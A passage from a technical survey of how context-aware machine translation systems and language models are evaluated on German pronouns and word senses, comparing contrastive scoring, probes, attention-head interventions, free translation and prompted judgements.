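A similar doubt applies to pronouns. To choose between *er*, *sie* and *es*, a system in principle has to find the nouns that *it* could refer to, pick the right one and know its German gender. Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020), in *ContraCAT*, asked which of these steps a Transformer that does well on ContraPro has learned. They trained it on 16.7 million subtitle examples, each with the preceding sentence in both languages. It scored 75.4% on ContraPro, while a version that saw only the current sentence scored 46%.

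They first altered ContraPro's preceding sentences in ways that should make no difference or that change the answer predictably.

| Change | Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put *it is true:* before the preceding sentence | 12,000 | 75.4% | 63.5% |
| Give the noun an owner (*the voice* → *Maria's voice*) | 3,838 | 72.9% | 58.3% |
| Replace the German noun with a synonym of another gender (*der Vorhang* → *die Gardine*, "curtain") | 1,531 | 69.8% | 64.1% |

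In the last row, the correct pronoun changes with the noun, so a system that follows the noun's gender should keep its score. Stojanovski and colleagues read 100 of these items and found unsuitable synonyms in 11. Those 11 items account for only 4 of the 14 cases in which the model went from right to wrong. After every change, the model still did far better than the version without context, so it gets information from the preceding sentence.

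Such changes show that a system is easily distracted, but they don't show which step fails. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore wrote templates that test one step at a time, with slots for animals, food, drinks and professions. The two nouns in a sentence always differ in gender, so the pronoun the model prefers shows which noun it treats as the antecedent. The last column gives the results after the additional training described below.

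| What the template tests | Example | No context | With context | After additional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a noun | *I saw a cat. It was big.* | 23% | 94% | 94% |
| Excluding people | *The cat and the actress were happy. However it was happier.* | 44% | 44% | 71% |
| Repeated words | *The dog ate the nut and the duck drank the tea. It drank the tea quickly.* | 33% | 47% | 51% |
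| Knowledge of the world | *The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry.* | 32% | 57% | 54% |
| *It* as an event | *The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise.* | 100% | 96% | 46% |
| *It* without a referent | *The cat ate the sausage. It was raining.* | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The model with context knew the genders of German nouns but was poor at finding the right noun. When it had to rule out a person as the referent, it always chose *es*. When the second sentence repeated a verb from the first, the model was right in 64% of cases if the verb came from the first clause and 39% if it came from the second, so it tended to choose the animal mentioned first. Its scores were near-perfect when *it* referred to an event or had no referent, but this proves little because *es* is always correct in those cases.

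The artificial wording probably isn't the main difficulty, because the model solved 94% of the sentences that test only gender, which are just as artificial. It could still play a part, since film dialogue rarely compares how happy cats and actresses are.

Despite its preference for *es*, the model preferred the feminine *sie* for *Wow! She unlocked it*, where *it* has no noun to refer to. Stojanovski and colleagues presume that this is because people usually unlock doors, and *Tür* is feminine. If so, the error resembles the one with *hot spring*, because a noun that often occurs with the verb supplies a gender that nothing in the text has established.

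They also tried to reduce the model's bias towards *es*. They took training examples where the noun that *it* refers to appeared in neither of the two sentences, and added copies with the other two German pronouns. After further training on these, accuracy on ContraPro rose from 75.4% to 85.3%. It went up by 24 points each for *er* and *sie* and down by 18 for *es*. On the templates, the model was no better at using knowledge of the world, hardly better with repeated words, and much worse when *it* refers to an event. A ten-point gain on ContraPro can therefore come mostly from a changed preference among the three pronouns rather than from better understanding.

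*Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) tests translation models on pronouns that only common sense can resolve. It uses Winograd schemas, sentences in which swapping one word changes which noun a pronoun refers to. Emelin and Sennrich found that the models are prone to biases here too and often fail to identify the information needed to resolve the pronoun.

### Where the decoder looks

The other approach examines the network itself. If a system uses context to translate an ambiguous noun, we might expect its decoder to spread its attention over the surrounding source words when translating that noun. In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) tested this with the German nouns of ContraWSD. For every translated word, they recorded how much attention the decoder gave to the corresponding source word.

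| Average attention to the corresponding source word | RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| All nouns | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguous nouns | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The Transformer gave more attention to ambiguous nouns than to ordinary ones, leaving less for the context. The RNN gave both kinds nearly the same attention. Translations were also more often right when the noun received more attention, partly because nouns with very little attention often went untranslated.

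Tang and colleagues concluded that this attention is not the main way context affects the choice of sense. The encoder processes the whole sentence, so its vector for *Schlange* may already contain the information needed to choose the sense.

### Reading the sense from the encoder

A year later, the same researchers tested that explanation in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019). They used a probe, a small classifier that learns to extract one kind of information from a network's internal vectors. The probe took a vector for the German noun and the vector of one possible translation, such as *snake*, and predicted whether that translation fit the noun in its sentence. They made about 50,800 such examples from the German–English items and 43,300 from the German–French ones, and kept 5,000 of each for testing.

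For comparison, they gave the classifier the noun's word embedding, the vector that represents the noun before the network processes the context. *Schlange* has the same embedding in every sentence, so the classifier can at best learn the noun's most frequent sense.

| Vector for the noun | English, RNN | English, Transformer | French, RNN | French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 63.1% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
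| Last encoder layer | 94.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Last decoder layer | 97.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

The first encoder layer brought most of the gain, and deeper layers added more. Marvin and Koehn had earlier found no benefit from deeper layers, but they used only 426 examples. The RNN's score in the table comes from a network that reads the sentence backwards. With a forward reading as well, the classifier reached 96.8% for English, close to the Transformer's score.

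To get the decoder's vectors, Tang and colleagues forced each system to produce the human translation, so the decoder had already seen the translator's English words up to the noun. Those words can reveal the noun's meaning. Tang and colleagues conclude that the encoder does most of the disambiguation, since the decoder adds only 1 to 3 points.

The measured gap of 23 to 34 points between embedding and encoder may be inflated. Each German–English sentence yields about seven examples, one for each candidate translation, and Tang and colleagues drew the test examples at random. If they drew them one by one, almost every test sentence also appeared in training with other candidates. The classifier could then have memorised a sentence's encoder vector along with its sense, which it could not do with embeddings. Splitting the data by sentence would show whether this inflated the gap.

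Even a flawless probe shows only that the encoder's vector contains information about the word's sense, not that the translation system uses it. The classifier learned from about 40,000 labelled examples which features of the vector go with which sense, but the decoder may use quite different features or not use the context in the vector at all. The probe's percentages are also not comparable with accuracy on ContraWSD, where a system has to score the correct translation above several wrong ones at once.

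Tang and colleagues also examined the encoder's self-attention. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns in the German–English test attended most to themselves. From the second layer on, much more of their attention went to other words. Ambiguous nouns attended to the context more than other nouns did, and their attention was concentrated on fewer words. This is consistent with the encoder using context to determine their meaning, but a large attention weight doesn't necessarily affect the translation.

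### Changing single attention heads

One can test for an effect by altering the weight and scoring the items again. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, did this with ContraPro. They fixed the attention that one head pays from the pronoun to the noun it refers to at a chosen share $C$. Attention weights come from raw scores $h$, which the network exponentiates and divides by their sum. If $A$ is the set of tokens that make up the noun, each of them gets the new score

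$$\tilde{h} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|A|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin A} e^{h_k}\right).$$

Suppose the noun is one token and the exponentiated scores of all other words add up to 3. For a share of 0.75, the noun's exponentiated score must be $3 \times 0.75 / 0.25 = 9$, because $9/(9+3) = 0.75$. The other words keep their proportions to one another.

In the English–German OPUS-MT model, which has only 6 layers of 8 heads, accuracy on ContraPro fell by more than 10 points when Mąka and colleagues reduced one decoder head's attention to the German noun to 1%. Accuracy rose by more than 5 points when they raised that attention to 99%. Other heads attended strongly to the relevant words, but changing their attention had no effect. A few heads that had barely attended to the noun improved the score when forced to attend to it.

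The fall shows that the unaltered model relies on this link, which a probe can't show. The rise shows only that the model can use a noun's gender once it has the right noun, because the researchers identified that noun for it. This agrees with ContraCAT, where gender was easy and finding the noun was hard.

Mąka and colleagues also made the gains permanent by training selected attention heads to attend to the noun. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points without harming translation quality. Their models still received the human German translation of the preceding sentence, which contains a reliable clue to gender.

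*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to four large language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The largest has 1,344 attention heads, and testing each on ten kinds of link between words would take 13,440 runs, or about 5,800 hours on a graphics processor. The study therefore used gradients to estimate how a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's preference for the correct word, and actually changed the weights only for the most promising 3%.

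The 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model starts from 83.1% on ContraPro. The table shows the effect of raising the attention of one of its heads to 99% and of training the same head to do this itself.

| Layer and head | The pronoun attends more to | Attention raised | Head trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, head 4 | German noun | +2.8 points | +2.7 points |
| 18, head 6 | German noun | +3.0 points | +2.3 points |
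| 21, head 15 | English pronoun | +3.6 points | +1.0 point |

With 12,000 items, a gain of 3 points is far outside the margin of error. Some heads, which Maka and colleagues call general-purpose, also helped in several target languages and with several kinds of link.

Strong attention did not mean a strong effect here either. The ninth head of layer 14 strongly attends to the English pronoun, but accuracy stayed within the margin of error when the researchers set that attention anywhere from 1% to 99%. They suggest that other heads do the same work and compensate. A head that has no effect when altered alone may therefore still be part of a mechanism that matters, which altering heads one at a time can miss.

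The 2026 study also covers Polish and Russian, as well as other phenomena, such as the verb that German needs where English has only *I did*. For most of these, Maka and colleagues made a contrastive test from ctxPro, a test set for checking a system's own output, by replacing the expected word with one drawn at random from the expected words of other items. They caution that the replacement may be morphologically implausible, for instance a verb in an impossible form. A model can reject such a sentence from its grammar, without using the context. The study used up to eight wrong versions per item to keep the test difficult, but adding versions doesn't make each one a better test of context. The results for German and French pronouns are more reliable, because they come from ContraPro and a similar French set with carefully constructed alternatives.

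### Association or understanding

On one reading, the systems have learned which words tend to occur together. Co-occurrence counts that ignore word order and grammar predict many of their errors, and adding an adjective that doesn't change the word's sense can make a system translate the boot of a car as footwear. The pronoun results support this reading, since most of the gain from retraining came from using one overused pronoun less often.

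The other reading starts from the fact that association is often good evidence. People would also read *hot spring* as water if *1988* didn't rule it out. A system can usually weigh such a clue against the rest of the sentence. Even when Emelin and colleagues chose adjectives strongly associated with the wrong sense, at least three quarters of them did not change the translation. The encoder's vectors reflect the whole sentence, and the head experiments show that at least one model relies on a link to the particular noun that determines the pronoun.

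The evidence on pronouns suggests that the models had learned real facts about German and could use the preceding sentence, but often relied on a simple preference instead of working out what the pronoun referred to. For word senses, nobody has yet run the decisive test on the same items, which is to alter the encoder features that a probe uses and see whether the translation changes accordingly.

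Most of these systems are small or several years old. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) provides newer evidence by giving familiar Chinese words new meanings. A prompt might state that 码农 ("programmer") means "apple" and then ask for an English translation of a sentence about either ripeness or employment. No association in the training data supports the new meaning, but nine language models, including GPT-5.5, adopted it in 75% of their translations. The rate was 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64% when it suited the old one.

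When the definition in the prompt was only that the word *may mean* "apple", the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 22 to 36 points. The models thus relied more on the sentence when the definition was less certain, as a careful reader would. Old associations still mattered, since the models adopted new meanings less often for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%). Even when instructed to ignore the new meaning, they used it in 60% of translations, so some of their apparent flexibility may be copying of an English word from the prompt.

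## Whether preferring the right sentence predicts writing it

A contrastive suite tests whether a model gives a reference translation a higher probability than a contrastive one. The model did not write either translation, and users see only its own 1-best translation. A model can rank the pair correctly and still make the same kind of error in its own translation, or rank the pair wrongly and translate the sentence well. When Müller and colleagues released ContraPro, they warned that a solved item shows only that the reference is more probable than its variants.

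### Three failed items and what the system wrote

Sennrich printed three agreement items that his pure character system failed, along with the system's translations. The costs in the table are the scores with the sign reversed, so a lower cost means a more probable sentence.

| Topic of the sentence | Reference | Wrong verb | Own translation | Error in the own translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the Swedish league | 0.149 | 0.137 | 0.090 | Plural verb for a singular subject |
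| Comedy show about friendship | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.129 | No verb for *taught* |
| Robert Lewandowski's chances | 0.551 | 0.507 | 0.046 | None |

When it translates, the system makes the error tested by the failed Swedish league item, but not the one tested by the Lewandowski item. The human translator of the Lewandowski sentence put the object first (*Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski*), while the system began with the player's name and got the verb right.

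The Lewandowski costs show that a system can be very unlikely to write either sentence in a test pair. This system's costs are averages per character, and the sentences have 65 to 71 characters. Multiplying cost by length gives totals of about 36 for the reference, 33 for the version with the wrong verb and 3 for the system's own translation. If the costs use natural logarithms, the system's own translation is more than a trillion times as probable as either sentence in the pair.

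Sennrich had two replies. First, the comedy-show translation has no verb to check for agreement, whereas scoring isolates the one error under study. Second, some applications need good scores for sentences that the system would not write itself. In interactive translation, a human translator types the beginning of a sentence and the system continues it. If she has typed *Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins*, the system must choose between *hatte* and *hatten*.

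### The verbs a model would use

A pair also tests only one verb, which may not be one the model would choose. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this matters for English language models. Suppose that after *The keys to the cabinet* a model gives *are* a probability of 0.6, *is* 0.1, *exist* 0.1 and *exists* 0.2. (The individual numbers are invented.) A test that uses only *be* would mark the model correct. But the model prefers the wrong form of *exist*, so it gets only one of the two verbs right, and if it chose among these four words at random according to their probabilities, it would be right 70% of the time.

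The last two figures correspond to two measures. If $L$ is a list of verbs, $c$ the beginning of the sentence, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ the right and wrong forms of a verb $v$, then

$$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{v \in L} \mathbf{1}\left[P(v_+ \mid c) > P(v_- \mid c)\right], \qquad \text{MW} = \frac{\sum_{v \in L} P(v_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{v \in L} \left(P(v_+ \mid c) + P(v_- \mid c)\right)}.$$

The equally weighted score (EW) counts every verb the same, so it measures whether the model can conjugate any verb. The model-weighted score (MW) measures how often the model would write a correct form. Newman and colleagues computed both with about 1,000 verbs per model. The table compares these scores for GPT-2 and BERT with results from the usual test, which uses a few hand-picked verbs. GPT-2 predicts each word from those before it, while BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides.

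| Sentence type | GPT-2: usual test | GPT-2: EW | GPT-2: MW | BERT: usual test | BERT: EW | BERT: MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Verb inside a *that* clause | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Prepositional phrase between subject and verb | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Templates from the BLiMP suite | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

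The hand-picked verbs make the models look better at conjugation in general than they are. Newman and colleagues also call the MW scores high, but that description fits some results better than others. On the BLiMP templates, for example, both models would write a wrong form nearly a fifth of the time. Part of GPT-2's shortfall is not a grammar error, because *The officer experience* can also begin a noun phrase.

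The number of errors also depends on how the model picks its words. For the blank in *The senators that the skater ___ are young*, the hand-picked verbs were *like*, *hate* and *love*, and BERT preferred the wrong form of *like*. It preferred the right form of the three verbs it considered most likely, *meet*, *encounter* and *see*, but the wrong forms still had 22% of the three verbs' total probability. Random sampling would therefore often produce an error, while always taking the most probable word gives the correct *meets*. Translation systems usually search for the most probable sentence, so MW probably overstates how many such errors they make.

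This problem is smaller in translation because the English source leaves the system far fewer verbs to choose from. The wording of the rest of the sentence is a bigger problem, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible translations. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore kept the score and changed the test sentences.

### Testing for errors that systems don't make

They reasoned that if a test targets an error that systems practically never make, any failures it reports are false alarms. They built English–German test sets for two such errors and, for comparison, two errors that systems are known to make.

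- *Ding* ("thing") replaces a random noun, as in vague speech. *Gegen Geschäftsschluss* ("towards close of trading") becomes *gegen Ding*.
- A genitive replaces the dative after prepositions such as *seit* ("since"), a mistake that German speakers make when they try to sound correct. *Seit dem Tag* becomes *seit des Tags*.
- The negative prefix *un-* disappears, so *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly") becomes *erwartet* ("expected").
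- A whole clause disappears.

The first two are implausible as machine errors. Both are rare in the training data, and the social reasons people have for talking this way don't apply to a network. Vamvas and Sennrich also found that translation systems very rarely produce either, whatever their quality.

They tested two kinds of Transformer and trained three of each. The large kind has 270 million parameters, was trained on 42.9 million sentence pairs, and reached an average BLEU score of 37.3. The distilled kind has 51 million parameters, was trained on the large kind's translations, and averaged 35.7.

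On human references, the distilled models failed 5.3% of the *Ding* items and 8.8% of the genitive items. These rates are far from how often the models actually write *Ding* for an ordinary noun or make the genitive error in their own translations.

### Distance from the model's own translation

Vamvas and Sennrich attribute these false alarms mainly to distributional discrepancy, the average gap between the score of the model's own translation $\hat{Y}_i$ and the better-scoring half of the test pair. With $n$ items, references $R_i$ and contrastive translations $C_i$, it is

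$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{score}(\hat{Y}_i \mid X_i) - \max\left(\text{score}(R_i \mid X_i),\ \text{score}(C_i \mid X_i)\right)\right].$$

One of their examples is *Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment*. A distilled model translated *committee* as *Ausschuss* and *appointment* as *Ernennung*, and scored its translation at −0.09. The human translator had chosen *Gremium* and *Personalie*, which are equally good, but the model scored that sentence at −3.61. It scored the other sentence in the pair, which has *Ding* in place of *Personalie*, at −2.34, so it failed the item. Its own translation scored 2.25 above the higher-scoring sentence in the pair.

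*Ding* scored higher here only because the model gave *Personalie* such a low probability that an absurd but common noun could beat it. When the reference uses the words the model would use, *Ernennung* scores −0.09 and *Ding* scores −1.25.

On the human *Ding* set, the discrepancy is 1.2 for the large models and 2.5 for the distilled ones. Because scores are averages per token, this means that a typical token in the test sentences is about 30% as probable as one in the model's own translation for the large models, and about 8% as probable for the distilled models. The distilled models were trained only on the large models' output, which is more uniform than human translations. Vamvas and Sennrich caution that discrepancies are not strictly comparable between models, and recommend using the measure to compare test sets on one model.

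### References written by machines

DistilLingEval, a suite covering eight error types, inserts errors into machine translations to bring its pairs closer to what systems write. Four commercial services each translated a quarter of the source sentences. A translation was accepted automatically if it contained the same relevant word as the human reference. If it contained the word from the wrong variant, it was checked by hand, and usually the human reference turned out to be wrong. Translations that matched neither were dropped.

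| Planted error | Large, human references | Distilled, human references | Large, machine references | Distilled, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1% | 94.7% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative | 95.4% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Prefix *un-* removed | 94.0% | 78.3% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Clause omitted | 75.5% | 71.3% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Wrong verb number | 97.1% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

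The false alarms almost disappear on machine references, but the two plausible errors remain. In subject-verb agreement, the distilled models trail the large ones by 5.7 points on human references but only 1.3 on machine references. So the distilled models' apparent loss of grammar seems to be mostly a lower tolerance for unfamiliar wording.

The distilled models fail on 8.6% of the agreement items with human references, three times the large models' 2.9%. With machine references, the rates are 2.1% and 0.8%, a ratio of 2.6. The distilled models may therefore be worse at agreement by about the factor that LingEval97 indicates, even though its human references make errors look about four times as frequent as machine references do. Only a count of agreement errors in the models' own translations could settle this, and Vamvas and Sennrich didn't make one.

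One objection to machine references is that they leave out the hard cases. One human reference says that Judah lost its land *mitsamt dem Tempel* ("along with the temple"), and a distilled model narrowly preferred the wrong genitive. The commercial translation uses *und* ("and") instead, where this error can't arise, so the item disappears. Vamvas and Sennrich accept that this bias exists but call it desirable, since a system that avoids a construction can't make errors in it.

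That defence holds only to the extent that the tested system avoids the same constructions as the commercial services do, and a weaker system may not. Also, only 6,701 of the 31,978 agreement items with human references have a counterpart with a machine reference, so the smaller gap between the models may be partly due to easier items. This explanation does not apply to *Ding*, because any noun can be used and the two sets are almost the same size (18,647 and 18,659 items), so the wording alone must account for nearly all of the improvement there.

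DistilLingEval also leaves little room to compare strong systems. A leading ensemble from the 2019 WMT competition scored 100.0% on five of the suite's eight error types, but only 87.1% on omitted clauses. Vamvas and Sennrich take the lower score as a sign that such systems still leave clauses out. Length normalisation may contribute to this result, because deleting a clause whose words are harder to predict than the rest raises the average score of the remaining words, even if the system would never omit that clause when translating.

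### ContraPro with the system's own translations

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt tested this more directly by having systems translate ContraPro's English sentences together with the preceding text. Their version of the test, GenPro, counts a translation as correct if it contains the expected German pronoun and neither of the other two.

The researchers trained several Transformers of the same size that differed in the source of their multi-sentence training examples. Some examples were web documents that exist in both languages. Others were German documents with English versions made by a translation system. The last column of the table gives the results when they supplied the human German text up to the word before the pronoun and let the system continue.

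| Multi-sentence training examples | Scored | Translated freely | Translated after human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.2% | – |
| Bilingual web documents | 71.6% | 41.9% | 67.5% |
| Both kinds | 76.5% | 47.8% | 72.2% |
| German documents with machine-made English | 77.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

The systems in the last two rows are 1.4 points apart when scored and 22.7 points apart when they translate. Scoring used all 12,000 items and the translation column covers only those whose antecedent is in another sentence, but this can't explain the contrast. If the scored gap on the cross-sentence items were also 22.7 points, the last system would have to trail by 84 points on the other 2,400 items, yet in free translation the two systems did about equally well on those, at 74.3% and 73.2%.

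The weaker system writes *es* too often. On cross-sentence items, it got 94% of *es* pronouns right, but only 30% of *sie* and 21% of *er*. The better system got 89%, 65% and 59%, respectively.

All three document systems did about equally well when given human text before the pronoun, so all of them can use the context. But two often fail to use it when they write the whole passage themselves. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that bilingual web documents contain machine translations. Many of these would have come from systems that translate one sentence at a time and so choose pronouns without context, and a model could learn to do the same. Scoring always supplies the human words up to the pronoun, so it can't detect this failure.

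A sentence-level system that received several sentences at once, without training on longer passages, scored 69.0%, close to the system trained on bilingual documents. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt call this a red flag and write that the gain does not show up in free translation, though in their own figures free translation also improved, from 33.2% to 46.3%.

GenPro makes errors, as they acknowledge. It can penalise a good translation that uses no pronoun and reward a pronoun that refers to something else. If a system translates "curtain" as *Gardine* (feminine) where the human wrote *Vorhang* (masculine), the correct pronoun is *sie*, but GenPro checks for *er*. These errors probably have little effect on the results here. The best system did equally well with and without the human text, so the same flaws are unlikely to explain why the other two systems each lost about 25 points.

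The difference between preferring the right sentence and writing it matters more for word senses. The sentence-level system that preferred the right sentence in 97.0% of ContraWSD items wrote the expected word in only 76.6% of its own translations. The check accepts only the word in the human reference, so *queue* counts as a failure if the human translator wrote *line*. The real accuracy must lie between the two figures.

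Scoring seems to predict free translation fairly well among systems with the same training data, and much less well when the systems were trained on different kinds of data. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten English–German document models that differed only in size, from 146 million to 977 million parameters. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 76% in scoring and from 58% to 69% in free translation, and the two measures gave the same order for 39 of the 45 pairs of models.

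### The same comparison for language models

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, used ContraPro to test whether language models prefer the right translation and whether they write it. The models included Tower and ALMA, which are versions of Llama 2 with additional training for translation. Each model received the five preceding sentences in both languages, and the antecedent was one to five sentences back. For comparison, they trained a small encoder-decoder Transformer on TED talks.

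| English–German system | Scored | Own translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 59.9% | 32.2% |
| ALMA 13B | 58.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.7% | 31.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 51.4% | 29.6% |

TowerInstruct and the small Transformer tie on contrastive accuracy, but the accuracy of their own translations differs by 24 points. Contrastive scoring also doesn't seem to show whether TowerInstruct uses the context. When random tokens replaced the preceding sentences, its contrastive accuracy was practically unchanged at 59.2%, but the accuracy of its own translations fell to 21.8%.

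Mohammed and Niculae conclude that language models translate better overall than encoder-decoder systems but handle pronouns worse. They compare the low figures in the right-hand column with the 33% expected from guessing, but that baseline doesn't quite fit, because a generated translation may contain none of the three pronouns. Some outputs were probably poor for other reasons too. EuroLLM's COMET score on these subtitles fell from 61.5 without context to 43.7 with the correct context, although context improved its translations of TED talks. The prompt may not have suited short lines of dialogue.

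Some of the scored figures are also suspect. On the French version, which has two options per item, ALMA 13B solved 9.8% of items. A model that ignored the context would get about half right, so a result this low probably comes from a fault in the scoring set-up. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

Researchers have found similar disagreements outside translation. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) reports that the answers language models give in general benchmarks differ significantly from the answers to which they assign the highest probability. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six language models use the pronouns a text gives for a person. They converted each data set to test both the probabilities the models assigned and the text the models wrote, and the two methods gave conflicting results for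 20.2% of the items.

The agreement between the two methods depended on where the sentences came from. For templates written by people, the correlation was close to zero, and no higher than 0.18 for any model and pronoun. When the researchers built the probability test from the model's own continuations, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.76. One would expect this if distance from a model's own text causes the problem, though part of the agreement is automatic, because the model wrote the rest of each sentence after choosing its pronoun. The check of the written text also makes mistakes, because it judges only the first pronoun, which may refer to someone else, so not all of the 20.2% reflects a real difference in behaviour.

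### When scoring is the better test

Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it. For most translation systems, this means checking their translations, but some uses resemble scoring because the system has to continue from words it would not have chosen. For example, a customer may require a particular technical term, or a translator may type the first half of a sentence. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written pairs for testing this kind of robustness. The distilled models' 91.4% on agreement is a warning for anyone who plans to use them interactively.

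Scoring is also better for studying what a model has learned, because the two sentences of a pair differ in only one respect. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that this matters because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, and the two sentences of a pair have nearly the same message. Their theory predicts that probability separates unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, and their tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs confirmed this. A low score for a single translation is therefore weak evidence that it contains a grammatical error.

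Experiments that alter a network, such as the attention-head study by Maka and colleagues, need the same control. If altering a head also changed the rest of the translation, the researchers could not attribute a change of pronoun to the head alone.

The gradients used to find influential heads were also useful only when they came from comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong pronouns. For EuroLLM 1.7B, these gradients ranked the heads with an average precision of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Gradients from the probability of the right pronoun alone had an average precision of 0.005.

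Contrastive scores mislead when readers treat the failure rate as the frequency of an error in real translations, or compare systems trained on different kinds of text. A test of an error that models hardly ever make when translating, like the one for *Ding*, can serve as a control. On human references, the distilled models fail on 8.6% of agreement items, but also on 5.3% of *Ding* items and 8.8% of genitive items, so their agreement result barely stands out from their results on errors they hardly ever make. The large models fail on 2.9%, 0.9% and 4.6% of these items, respectively.

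Checking the translations themselves takes more work. If a system gets the verb wrong in 2.1% of sentences, a reader has to read about 1,000 translations to find 21 errors, and the estimated error rate would still have a margin of error of almost one percentage point.

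## Asking a chat model to choose between translations

With a large language model, a tester can run a contrastive test without computing any scores. The tester puts the source sentence and both translations into a prompt and asks which translation is better. This works even with commercial chat models whose providers don't release the probabilities needed for scoring.

Asking a chat model to choose between two translations is also a different test, because it measures the model's stated judgement of translations it is given, not how likely the model is to write them.

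### Combining the two orders

The prompt usually numbers the two translations, and the model answers "1" or "2". Many models favour one of the numbers whatever it stands for, so testers show each item twice, once in each order. If $p_1$ is the prompt that lists the reference as 1 and $p_2$ the prompt that lists it as 2, the model prefers the reference when

$$\log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1) + \log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2) > \log P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1) + \log P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2).$$

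Suppose a model answers "1" with a probability of 0.9 when the reference comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. It picks option 1 both times, so a tester who sees only the answers counts one success and one failure. But the products of the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the reference and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the other translation, so the item counts as solved under the formula.

### When judgement and probability disagree

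*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with direct probability measurement on English. After *The keys to the cabinet*, for instance, a tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to *are* and *is*, or show the model the phrase and ask which word is likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

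Hu and Levy tested six models, the newest being versions of GPT-3.5, on 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as well as on word prediction and plausibility. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave better results than prompting. The two methods also agreed less on individual items as the task moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

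The results differ for larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested both methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 English sentence pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when prompted.

Both methods had high accuracy but often failed on different items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the items, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they disagreed on about one item in seven.

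Song and colleagues also found that a model's stated judgements predict its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random start. A stated judgement is therefore evidence about what a model can recognise, but not a report of what it would write.

Asking a model to choose between sentences may sometimes give better evidence than comparing their probabilities. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on sentences in which emphasis must fit the context. For example, *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR* fits as an answer to *Who did Phil give a book to?*, but *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* doesn't. Small models did better when Pasternak compared probabilities, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences. The largest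 reached 95.3% with one of the prompts.

Pasternak suspects that models rarely write emphasis unless asked, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities is noisy. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but it fell less for the prompted choice, which was significantly more accurate than comparing probabilities in 12 cases, up from 5.

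This resembles the false alarms that Vamvas and Sennrich found when human references were worded very differently from a system's own output, so a prompted choice might avoid some of them. No published study appears to have tested this by running both methods on a translation suite.

### Twelve models on DiscEvalMT

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) prompted models to choose between translations from DiscEvalMT, an English–French suite that Bawden and colleagues wrote by hand in 2018. The suite has 200 items for pronouns and 200 for word choice. Each item has two English sentences, a French translation of the first, and two French versions of the second.

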